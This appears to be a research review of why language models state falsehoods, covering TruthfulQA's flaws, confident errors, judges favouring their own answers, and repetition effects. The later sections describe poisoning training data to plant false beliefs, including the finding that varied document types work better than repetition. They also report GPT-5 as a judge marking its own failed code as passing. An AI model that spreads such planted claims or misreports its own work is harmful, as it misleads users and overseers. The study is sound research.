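*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers wanted to elicit imitative falsehoods, which they define as false answers that are likely given the model's training text. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more without testing them.

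GPT-3 did best, giving truthful answers to 58% of questions when the prompt encouraged truthfulness, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model could score 100% by replying "No comment" to everything. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, and 42% were informative but false.

Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Part of the trend could therefore come from small models giving vague answers that are hard to get wrong.

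A multiple-choice version makes that explanation less likely, because the models do not write anything. Lin and colleagues computed the likelihood of each true and false reference answer and took the true answers' share of the total:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} P(a \mid x)}{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} P(a \mid x) + \sum_{a \in \text{false}} P(a \mid x)}$$

This directly tests whether answer likelihood favours the truth over a myth. No model did significantly better than guessing, and the larger ones again did worse. The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, so the form of the questions was probably not the problem.

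These results are dated because they come from models with little or no post-training. Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to improve truthfulness more than making models larger would.

### Why a high score now means less

In 2025, Lin and colleagues released a version with one true and one false answer per question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, report that contemporary models approach the human baseline on it. They also cite a public leaderboard where the best score in May 2026 was only 66.9%, but the top model had 8 billion parameters, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

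Contamination is one reason to distrust high scores. *HalluLens* describes the benchmark as saturated because its questions have entered models' training data, and says some of its reference answers are wrong. A model could have memorised "nothing" as the right answer to the mirror question and still repeat superstitions the benchmark doesn't cover.

The wording of an answer also helps predict whether it is true. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six surface features of an answer, including length, hedging and number of negative words. Without seeing the questions, it identified true and false answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Negation was the most useful clue. "Nothing" appeared in 61 true answers and no false ones, and "no" in 195 true answers and 49 false ones. This pattern is partly unavoidable, because the correct reply to a question about a superstition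 is usually a denial. But a model could therefore do fairly well by denying whatever the question suggests.

Namjoo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 4-billion-parameter model, trained on the answer choices without the questions, scored 83%. The model may have known some of the choices were false, so surface clues may not explain its whole score.

To clean the benchmark, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair of answers that most reinforced the surface pattern and retrained the classifier, until its AUROC was close to chance. They then put back any pairs they could without restoring the pattern. The cleaned set has 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy on it is 52.2%.

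They also wrote 131 new pairs with the clues reversed, so that the false answer had the negation and hedging and the true answer was a short positive statement. A classifier using Llama 3.2 3B's internal representations chose the true answer in 26.7% of these pairs after training on the full benchmark and 45.0% after training on the cleaned one. It had evidently learned from the full benchmark to prefer the style of a debunking. The effect varied between models, and on 131 pairs with naturally written answers, cleaning the benchmark made no consistent difference. These were small trained classifiers, so the experiment is a reason for caution about training on TruthfulQA, but it does not show that high-scoring assistants rely on the same clues.

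Models rank in roughly the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.915 across 14 open models. The largest of these had 14 billion parameters, so the comparison does not show how well frontier models would do on the cleaned questions.

### Popular errors and invented ones

TruthfulQA tests only imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that repeat what many people believe and write down. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. In an example of an invented detail from *HalluLens*, a user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and the model describes its unique collection of novels. No such shop exists, and nobody believed in it before the model answered. *HalluLens* uses "hallucination" only for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt,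 and treats a false answer that agrees with the training data as a failure of factuality.

The model's confidence should look different in the two cases. It is likely to repeat the claim about arthritis each time someone asks, while its details about Storyhouse will probably vary, as DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday did. But the answers may all agree that the shop exists, because the question presupposes it. Asking repeatedly is therefore a better check on details than on a question's premise. Tone doesn't help distinguish the cases, because the model can describe the shop as fluently as it repeats the claim about arthritis.

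### Errors that come back every time

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also fail to reveal errors in ordinary trivia. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 questions. Each model gave an answer with a stated confidence and then answered three more times. After the researchers checked the marking by hand and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek had nine errors and Sonnet eight. For four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's, the model repeated the wrong answer all three times.

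With so few errors, these shares are very uncertain. A standard 95% interval for DeepSeek's share, four out of nine, is about 14% to 79%. Meyer and colleagues call the repeated errors, including one about the origin of the ambulance, shared misconceptions. But they did not measure how many people believe these answers, so some may be mistakes peculiar to the models.

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than repetition did:

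| | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.956 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.937 | 0.790 |

The repeated errors cannot have had very high stated confidence compared with the right answers. DeepSeek's 9 errors and 90 right answers make 810 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.956 means that the error had the higher stated confidence in about 36 of them, with ties counting half. Even if all 36 involved the four repeated errors, each of those errors would on average have outranked only about 9 of the 90 right answers. The same calculation for Sonnet gives at most 23 of 91. On these questions, a probability-based rule that used stated confidence could have dropped most of the errors that a rule based on repetition would have kept.

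A confidence threshold would still be sensitive to how the request is worded. When the researchers reworded the request for confidence in the same answers, 4% to 9% of the answers moved from one side of a 0.8 threshold to the other. Automatic scoring had also marked four of DeepSeek's right answers and three of Sonnet's as wrong, and a confident right answer that is marked wrong looks like an overconfident error.

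### Certainty despite knowing better

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied another kind of confident error, in which the model can answer correctly but doesn't. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again using two other prompts. One prompt began with a child asking for help with a school project, and the other described two students taking a test and contained small spelling mistakes. With these prompts, the model got some of the questions wrong.

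The researchers measured the certainty of each answer in three ways: the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and how much the meaning varied between repeated answers. They set the threshold for "certain" at the point that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B made some of the same confident errors in both settings. The overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for random samples of its errors, so the confident errors were not just noise. Post-training increased confidence in errors. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Certainty in errors was about the same in a 27-billion-parameter model as in a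 9-billion-parameter one, or slightly higher.

These results show that a model can assign a high token probability to a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. They are not evidence about popular misconceptions, because a model that always replies that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis would fail the first check, and Simhi and colleagues would have excluded the question. They leave consistent errors to future work.

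### Token probability and false memories

One preprint, Bryan Sanchez's *Confidence Cartography* (2026), compares token probability with the share of people who hold a false belief. It studies the "Mandela effect", in which many people share the same false memory, such as remembering the Berenstain Bears, from a series of children's books, as the "Berenstein" Bears. Sanchez fed the false and the correct version of each item to Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and took the ratio of the probabilities the models gave to the words. He then correlated this ratio with the share of people who hold the false memory.

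The human figures come from YouGov's *Mandela Effect* (2022), a survey of 1,000 American adults. Only 13% held the false memory that gave the effect its name, that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s, while 57% gave the right answer. But on seven of the survey's nine items, the false memory was more common than the accurate one.

The rank correlation was 0.718 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.652 for two other sizes. According to the preprint's abstract, these figures come from only 13 items, but the project page refers to nine, the number in the survey. With 13 items, a correlation of 0.718 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.9. The models are small and had no post-training, so the result may not apply to current assistants.

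Sanchez concludes that token probability tracks how easily a belief spreads in text rather than whether it is true. Training on text would lead one to expect this, but his other results complicate the conclusion. On 25 pairs of medical claims, each with one true and one false version, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's probabilities identified the true version with 88% accuracy, and larger models did better on a general test of true and false statements. If a higher probability marked the true version in these tests, token probability tracked truth quite well.

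The false memories also involve wording. Surnames end in "-stein" much more often than "-stain", which could make "Berenstein" more probable to a model and make people more likely to misremember "Berenstain" that way, even if neither had often seen the wrong spelling. A model that gives a high probability to "Luke, I am your father", a popular misquotation from *Star Wars*, may only be predicting what people write, and might still give the correct line when asked for it.

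### What recent models still get wrong

Famous myths are easier for models to reject than other errors, because many people have written that these myths are false. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that models did better than people on myths such as the idea that handwriting reveals personality. But *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) found the reverse for 28 statements about autism. Models gave wrong answers 44.8% of the time and people 36.2%, though about a fifth of the people were close to someone with autism. The models did better than people on widely debunked claims, such as the claim that screen use causes autism, and worse on subtler ones, such as the claim that autistic people repeat words without meaning. The best model tested was GPT-4, from 2023, so the overall error rate is a poor guide to current systems.

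Models have more trouble with recently revised findings, because much of the older text was written by experts who were right by the standards of their time. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 medical questions on which the consensus had changed and found that all eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model may justify an outdated cancer treatment with evidence that was valid under earlier guidelines, which makes the error harder to spot.

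In the newest study, *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used 1,709 guideline revisions to test whether 14 models' recommendations followed updated guidelines. Even with the new guidance in the prompt, models recognised a change in the advice more often than they fully applied it, by 20.1 percentage points in the strongest model. In the small Qwen3-4B, 90.8% of responses recognised the revision, 80.2% were clinically correct and 58.5% fully incorporated it. An instruction to prioritise the revised evidence made Qwen3-4B's answers more correct and reduced outdated content, but did not significantly improve full incorporation. An incomplete update isn't always a false statement, so these figures overstate how often models assert the old advice.

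Models sometimes favor current advice over outdated advice. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on what medical guidelines recommended in a given year. Accuracy on superseded guidelines was only 25% to 54% of accuracy on current ones. If models tend to ignore the year and give the newest advice they know, they have replaced a good deal of what they learned from older text. The risk of outdated answers would then be greatest for changes that are too recent to have produced much text, or that came after the model's training ended.

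Errors within a profession could be even more persistent, because the people who write most about a subject may share the mistake. According to *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), over 90% of teachers endorse "learning styles", the idea that pupils learn best when teaching matches their preferred style. Extensive research has found no such benefit. It doesn't follow that models agree with the teachers, and a current model may well reject the idea because researchers have debunked it many times.

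A benchmark can include a misconception only after someone has shown it to be false, and by then the correction is usually in the text that models learn from. Tests like TruthfulQA are therefore biased towards misconceptions whose corrections models have had a chance to learn. If a whole profession still makes a mistake, the answer key would list it as true, and a model that repeated it with high confidence would be marked correct.

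## Do models prefer their own answers because they find them probable?

When a user disputes a model's answer, the model has to judge between its own answer and another. Models that act as judges often rate their own text above other text of equal quality, a tendency called self-preference. One explanation is that models assign higher probability to their own text and rate text more highly because it is probable. This seems to account for some of the preference. Models also favour text that they recognise as theirs, and sometimes the model's answer is better. Most of the experiments use chat replies, essays or code, so they are indirect evidence about disputed facts.

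### Why a model's own text is probable to it

A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. Suppose a model writes "big" 80% of the time and "large" 20% of the time, while a user does the reverse. The model's average surprisal at this word is 0.50 in its own text and 1.33 in the user's (perplexities of about 1.6 and 3.8), even though neither text is better.

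This follows from the same split as the pretraining loss, with the writer's word choices in place of the training text. The KL divergence is zero when the model is the writer and positive for anyone who writes differently. A very predictable writer's text can still have lower perplexity than the model's own, because the other term in the sum is smaller when the writer's choices vary less. This seems uncommon in practice. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) reports that each model checked had lower average perplexity for its own replies than for other models' replies.

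If a model judges answers partly by how probable they are, the user's answer starts at a disadvantage. The model is also less useful when it rechecks its own answer. It gave that answer because it was probable, and if it approves the answer for the same reason, its approval adds no new evidence.

### Comparing judges with human votes

Wataoka and colleagues used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, read replies from two models and vote for the better one. They had eight models judge pairs of replies and measured how often each agreed with the human vote. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time when people preferred GPT-4's own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The study measures self-preference as the difference between these two rates. GPT-4's was 0.52, the largest of the eight, and three models had slightly negative values.

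When a judge that favours its own replies picks one of them, its choice is weak evidence that the reply is better. GPT-4 chose its own reply 94.5% of the time when people thought it better and 57.5% of the time when they thought it worse. If each reply is equally likely to be better beforehand and we treat the human vote as correct, GPT-4 choosing its own reply raises the probability that this reply is better from 50% to only 62%, while choosing the other reply raises that reply's probability to 89%.

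The bias itself is probably smaller than 0.52. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of these comparisons, so many of the votes against it may have been close calls. Even an unbiased judge would disagree with people more often on close calls than on clear ones.

To test whether perplexity explains self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues computed each judge's perplexity for both replies in each pair and grouped the pairs by the difference. In each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose a given reply. Four of the six open models in this test favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated pairs that included the judge's own reply from pairs that did not. At similar perplexity differences, four of the six judges chose their own replies about as often as other models' replies. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference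 comes from a preference for low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it.

This is good evidence that perplexity matters, but weaker evidence that it fully explains self-preference. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so the test leaves out the model with the strongest bias. One of the open models, oasst-pythia-12b, had lower perplexity for its own text and favoured low-perplexity replies more than people did, yet its self-preference was slightly negative. The researchers also did not change the perplexity of any reply, so the judges may have favoured probable text for some other quality it has.

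### When the model's answer may really be better

A model that writes better answers than other models should prefer its own. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5 72B chose its own replies over those of a similar-sized Llama model 52.3% of the time. A panel of three other models chose Qwen's replies 54.5% of the time, so Qwen, if anything, slightly underrated its own. But the panel's models have biases too, and they agreed with human judges on only 74% of a sample of 100.

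Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem, because a program can determine whether an answer is right. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used such tasks in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025). *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) cites their study as showing that some self-preference reflects better answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports Chen and colleagues' other main finding, that judges also tend to favour their own answers when these are objectively worse.

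Pombal and colleagues extended the approach to rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for an answer. Twelve models wrote answers and also judged them. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a test that the code either passed or failed. The researchers looked only at tests that the code had actually failed and counted how often the judge wrongly said that it had passed. If *O*(*J*, *G*) is the share of model *G*'s failures that judge *J* marks as passes, the self-preference ratio is

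$$R(J) = \frac{O(J, J)}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{G \in S} O(J, G)}$$

where *S* is the set of models outside the judge's own family. A ratio of 1 means that the judge is no more lenient towards itself than towards unrelated models. Some results on LiveCodeBench were:

| Judge | Own failures marked as passes | Unrelated models' failures marked as passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
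| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

Gemma missed over half of its own failures but was just as lenient with other models, so its ratio is close to 1. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of the twelve and had by far the highest ratio.

A strong programmer's mistakes may be subtler than a weak one's, so GPT-5's failures may be harder for any judge to detect. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code, so the difficulty of the tests cannot explain the whole gap.

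Another explanation, that GPT-5 repeats its mistake, is harder to exclude. If it misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code, it may misunderstand the problem in the same way when it judges the code, and so defend a wrong answer without favouring itself. The ratio cannot distinguish this from favouritism.

It is unclear whether better models favour their own answers less. Chen and colleagues found that self-preference fell with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 41.7 percentage points in the smallest model to 2.1 in one with 14 billion parameters. But in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of replies that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale, and found that more capable models were often no less biased and sometimes more biased. Very small models are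 often poor judges, and Yang and colleagues excluded models that could not reliably pick the better of two clearly unequal replies, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Perplexity and recognition

Pombal and colleagues also tested whether self-preference disappears among texts of similar perplexity. For each of nine open models, they divided all the answers it judged into four equal groups by perplexity. In the lowest-perplexity group, the average ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.48 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), so perplexity does not seem to account for all of the self-preference on code. The lowest-perplexity answers showed very little self-preference on HealthBench (1.03), where models judge answers to medical questions, and none on IFEval (0.94), which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas.

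Each group covers a wide range of perplexities, though, so even among the lowest-perplexity answers, a judge may find its own code more probable than other models' code. The judges' own answers rarely fell in the other three groups, so the ratios there are too unreliable to help. The result counts against the claim that perplexity fully explains why models prefer their own answers, but doesn't disprove it.

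Recognition had a clearer relation to self-preference. The researchers asked each judge whether it had written each answer, then divided the judge's own answers by its reply:

| | Ratio when the judge recognised its answer | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On code, judges were lenient towards answers they recognised as their own and stricter than usual towards those they did not. The difference on IFEval could be due to chance. Judges may favour answers because they recognise them, but they may also identify code as their own because it looks right or is what they would have written. Perplexity could then be one of the clues judges use to recognise their own text, in which case the explanations based on recognition and perplexity overlap.

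### Preference within a model family

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they may assign high probability to each other's text. Awuni and colleagues tested this with four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A judge from each family compared pairs of other models' replies to 194 open-ended prompts, evaluating each pair in both orders.

The researchers measured family preference by comparing the support a family's replies got from its own judge with the support they got from the other three judges. Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 percentage points, while Gemma's was 8.4 and Llama's was 3.4. The most natural measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, was misleading because it mostly reflected reply quality. It showed a strong bias for Qwen (0.160), which wrote the best replies, and almost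 none for Yi (−0.004), which wrote the worst.

Replies from the judge's own family were about twice as probable per token to the judge as replies from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the effect of shared family on the log-odds of winning fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Shared family multiplied a reply's odds of winning by about 1.35 before the adjustment and 1.12 after it.

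The 61% is not the share of family preference that probable wording causes. Meeting standards the judge has learned could make a reply both probable and well rated, and the researchers measured probability only over the first 400 characters. Still, the two studies that most carefully separate perplexity from other influences suggest that it is closely related to preference for familiar text, though some preference seems to remain without it.

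### Changing the style or the apparent author

Experiments that change one feature of an answer give better evidence about causes. Chen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both competing replies in the same style, such as humorous, while keeping their content. Rewriting the replies in an "attractive" style reduced the self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 3.3 to 1.4. Much of the smaller model's bias therefore depended on wording. But rewriting a model's reply makes it both less probable to the model and harder for the model to recognise, so this experiment can't show which of the two changes reduced the bias.

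*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) keeps an answer's wording fixed and changes only its apparent author. The answer appears either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. The researchers measure the model's confidence in every answer option, including the wrong ones, using P(True), a percentage and seven verbal labels from "very low" to "very high". They conclude that models are overconfident in their own responses.

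This design is relevant to disputes between a user and a model, where the model's first answer is in the assistant's message and the user's alternative is in the user's message. The design has the same layout but compares identical answers, so a gap in confidence would mean that the model treats its own side of the conversation as more reliable. Quality and wording can't explain the gap, and neither can recognition of style, because the model need not have written the answer.

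Trusting assistant messages more than user messages can be sensible, because most of the assistant messages that a chat model sees in training are probably accurate, while users often make mistakes. On Elga's account of disagreement, a better record is a legitimate reason to favour one party. But the advantage should match the difference in accuracy, and overconfidence means that it is too large. Kim and Kang's finding that stated confidence slightly favoured a model's own wrong answers over another model's is consistent with this, although those answers also differed in wording.

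### How far this applies to disputed facts

The experiment closest to a factual dispute is in *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of language bias. Models chose between a right and a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, with one answer in English and the other in another language. Neither answer was the model's own. When the question was in English, most models tended to favour the English answer, whether or not it was right.

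Zhou and colleagues tested whether this was only a preference for low perplexity. To keep unfamiliar phrasing from distorting the measurement, they collected the judge's natural reply to each question, then had GPT-4.1 fit both answers into that style. They computed perplexity over the words of the answer alone. For M-Prometheus-14B, an open model built for judging, the correlation between preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Among pairs with the same difference in perplexity, the languages of the answers still affected the judge's choice.

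Some of this correlation should exist even in a good judge, because in factual disputes, unlike in essays, a high probability can reflect knowledge. A model that knows the capital of Australia will usually find "Canberra" more probable than "Sydney", and it should prefer "Canberra". The preference becomes a bias when the probability comes from phrasing or from how often people repeat a mistake. However, Zhou and colleagues note that phrasing still adds some noise to their perplexities, which would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

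Style probably matters less when both answers are short, since "Bell" and "Meucci" leave little room for it to vary. It may matter more in a real conversation, where the user might object to a polished paragraph with a hurried line containing a typo. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 preferred its own reply, which began by explaining that it could not see objects, while people preferred one that just gave the list. The researchers found that GPT-4's bias often concerned differences like this, with no clear factual error on either side.

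Other results from Pombal and colleagues suggest that self-preference extends to factual disputes. On IFEval, it was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly, as in a dispute, than when they checked each answer against a rubric. On HealthBench, judges favoured themselves about as much on accuracy criteria as on those for completeness or communication quality. But these judges assessed whole answers without an objection from a user, and a user who insists may push the model away from its own answer.

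The size of the bias is therefore uncertain for factual questions. A ratio of 20 on failed code tests is weak evidence of how often GPT-5 would wrongly prefer its own answer about the telephone, since checking code takes reasoning that recalling a name does not. The repeated mistake is the part most likely to carry over to factual questions. A model that has learned the myth that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis can state it and then approve it on review, even with no preference for its own text.

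A developer could put both answers in equally plain words and hide who wrote each one, but neither step would correct a false belief. A second model might correct one. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five models from different families lowered the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20.15 to 4.18. But these five judges still tended to accept the same failed answers more often than chance would predict, and models from different families are especially likely to share an error when it is a popular myth.

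## Does repeating a claim make a model more likely to accept it?

Models from different developers can make the same mistake because they learned from similar text, so someone who wants models to accept a false claim could try repeating it. Repeating a claim within a conversation makes some models rate it as truer and has no such effect on others. Any effect is limited to that conversation because the model's parameters stay the same. Repetition in training data changes the parameters, so it can affect every later conversation. Training on many documents that assert a false claim can make a model repeat and defend it, especially when the claim is plausible. There is much less evidence that flooding the web with false claims has changed what models learn.

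### Repetition within a conversation

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the same illusory truth experiment on 1,000 people and on GPT-3. They wrote 100 statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome". Each participant rated 32 statements from 1 to 6, then a second set of 32, half of which were repeats. Each rating was for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement was). GPT-3 kept no memory between requests, so the second prompt listed the ratings it had already given. They ran this procedure 1,000 times with different selections of statements.

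They then compared each statement's average rating when it was new, *r*, with its average rating after an earlier exposure, *r*′:

$$r' = r + \text{offset} + \text{tilt} \times (r - 3.5)$$

When people or GPT-3 had first rated a statement for something other than truth, they later rated it as more true. For a statement that starts at 3.5, the middle of the scale, the rise (the offset) was 0.26 points for people (95% interval 0.12 to 0.39) and 0.54 for GPT-3 (0.22 to 0.95). The other three ratings did not rise significantly in either group, so repetition raised judged truth in particular. The tilt was −0.15 for people and −0.18 for GPT-3, which means that truth ratings rose less for statements that already seemed true.

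Despite the similar averages, there were some large differences between GPT-3 and people. GPT-3 gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, while people gave it 2.0, and the effect of repetition varied much more from statement to statement in GPT-3 than in people. In the second prompt, GPT-3 was also told that it had rated these statements before, whereas people had to remember this themselves.

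Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, reused the 100 statements to test four newer but small models. Each model played a social media user and reacted to five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. With the feeds still in its context, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. Across 336,000 ratings, repeated statements differed from new ones by these amounts:

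| | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

GPT-5 nano's differences for truth and importance were not statistically significant. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose most. They attribute Qwen's results to mere exposure, a tendency to rate familiar things higher on any scale.

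The conclusion about Gemma depends partly on the statistical method. In a simpler regression, with Gemma's outputs sampled more randomly, statements that started with a neutral rating rose by 0.87 points for truth and 0.88 for importance. Llama was the only model whose ratings rose for truth alone, and they rose by about a tenth of a point.

The other posts in the feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, while repetition, the choice of model and the type of rating together explained 6.4%. Larger models may behave differently. Bouleimen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which repeated false information in the prompt had little effect on GPT-4o but quickly affected the accuracy of Llama 2 13B.

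Phrasing can matter as well as repetition. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that AI agents usually acted on flat assertions in their stored notes, whatever the source, but acted on hedged ones much less often.

### False claims in training data

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested repetition in continued pretraining, in which developers train an existing model on new text to keep it up to date. They paired 52 well-established facts with plausible wrong answers, such as the claim that ice hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on passages in the style of news reports, encyclopaedia entries, forum threads, social media posts and academic papers. Between 10% and 100% of the passages contained the false version.

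| Share of false passages | How often the models gave the planted answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% to 28% |
| 50% | over 60% in most models |
| 90% or 100% | 79% to 91% |

Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The model with 3 billion parameters gave the planted answer least often, and the largest model gave it most often when nearly all the passages were false. Ambiguous answers became rarer as the share of false passages rose, falling from 35% to 15% in the 3-billion-parameter model. The models were therefore switching to the false answer and not just answering less clearly. All four mixtures contained false passages, so it is unclear how many of the errors were caused by those passages when they made up 10% of the mixture. Small models may have given some of these wrong answers anyway.

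The researchers measured a model's preference as the log-likelihood of the correct answer minus that of the planted one, so a negative value means the planted answer is more probable. To see where this preference changed, they used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. When asked for the horse-like animal with black and white stripes, a heavily trained model favoured "zebra" in its early layers but switched to "okapi" at layer 9. For the fastest animal, the preference for "cheetah" over "tiger" collapsed only around layer 26. These are two illustrative cases, and the researchers leave the causes to future work.

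Churina and colleagues' own results for the hockey question cast doubt on their suggestion that the false passages overwrite the original fact. After training on 10% false passages, the model gave the planted answer to a fill-in-the-blank version of the question, but it gave that answer to the direct question only at 100%. Some knowledge of the puck evidently survived, and the wording of the question affected whether the model used it.

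A model may repeat a planted claim without relying on it elsewhere. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also apply such claims to related tasks and defend them when challenged. They had a language model write documents set in a world where a false claim was true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this training with stating the claim in the prompt and with editing the model's parameters directly.

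The 24 false claims ranged from plausible to absurd:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries;
- events the model could have known about, such as a golfer turning down a move to a new league;
- technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane;
- obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

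Models trained on the documents applied most of the claims to related tasks. A model that had learned cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. The trained models also mostly kept to the claims when they were told they had just learned something false and when they debated another model for four turns. Models that had only read a claim in the prompt often gave it up. When Qwen3 32B reasoned longer about six planted claims, for up to 1,200 tokens, it still accepted them about as often.

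Models accepted plausible claims more readily than absurd ones. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers on the internal activations of a smaller Llama model to separate planted false claims from true ones. The classifiers identified most of the planted claims as false, but missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

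The model already tended to favour some of the plausible claims before it was trained on them. For events after the original training data ended, the researchers had chosen surprising real events and planted the more predictable alternative. The classifiers may also have detected something other than falsehood, since the planted documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

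A claim also generalized better to related questions when the model was trained on many kinds of document rather than on paraphrases of one description. A campaign that published the same sentence thousands of times might therefore influence a model less than one that put the claim in news reports, textbooks and manuals.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, compared putting false claims in a model's prompt with training the model on them. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in Qwen3 8B's internal activations as it processed an answer based on a false claim. In the ordinary model, these words appeared much more strongly when the claim was in the prompt than when the prompt was empty. A version trained on documents asserting the claim showed no such increase, although the words still appeared for other false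 claims.

Training can also make a model more likely to accept claims in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about 10,000 false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag. The share of answers that treated these facts as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% before training to 86% after. Differences in training might explain why repetition affected Gemma and Qwen so much more than GPT-5 nano, though nobody has tested this.

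### Flooding the web with false claims

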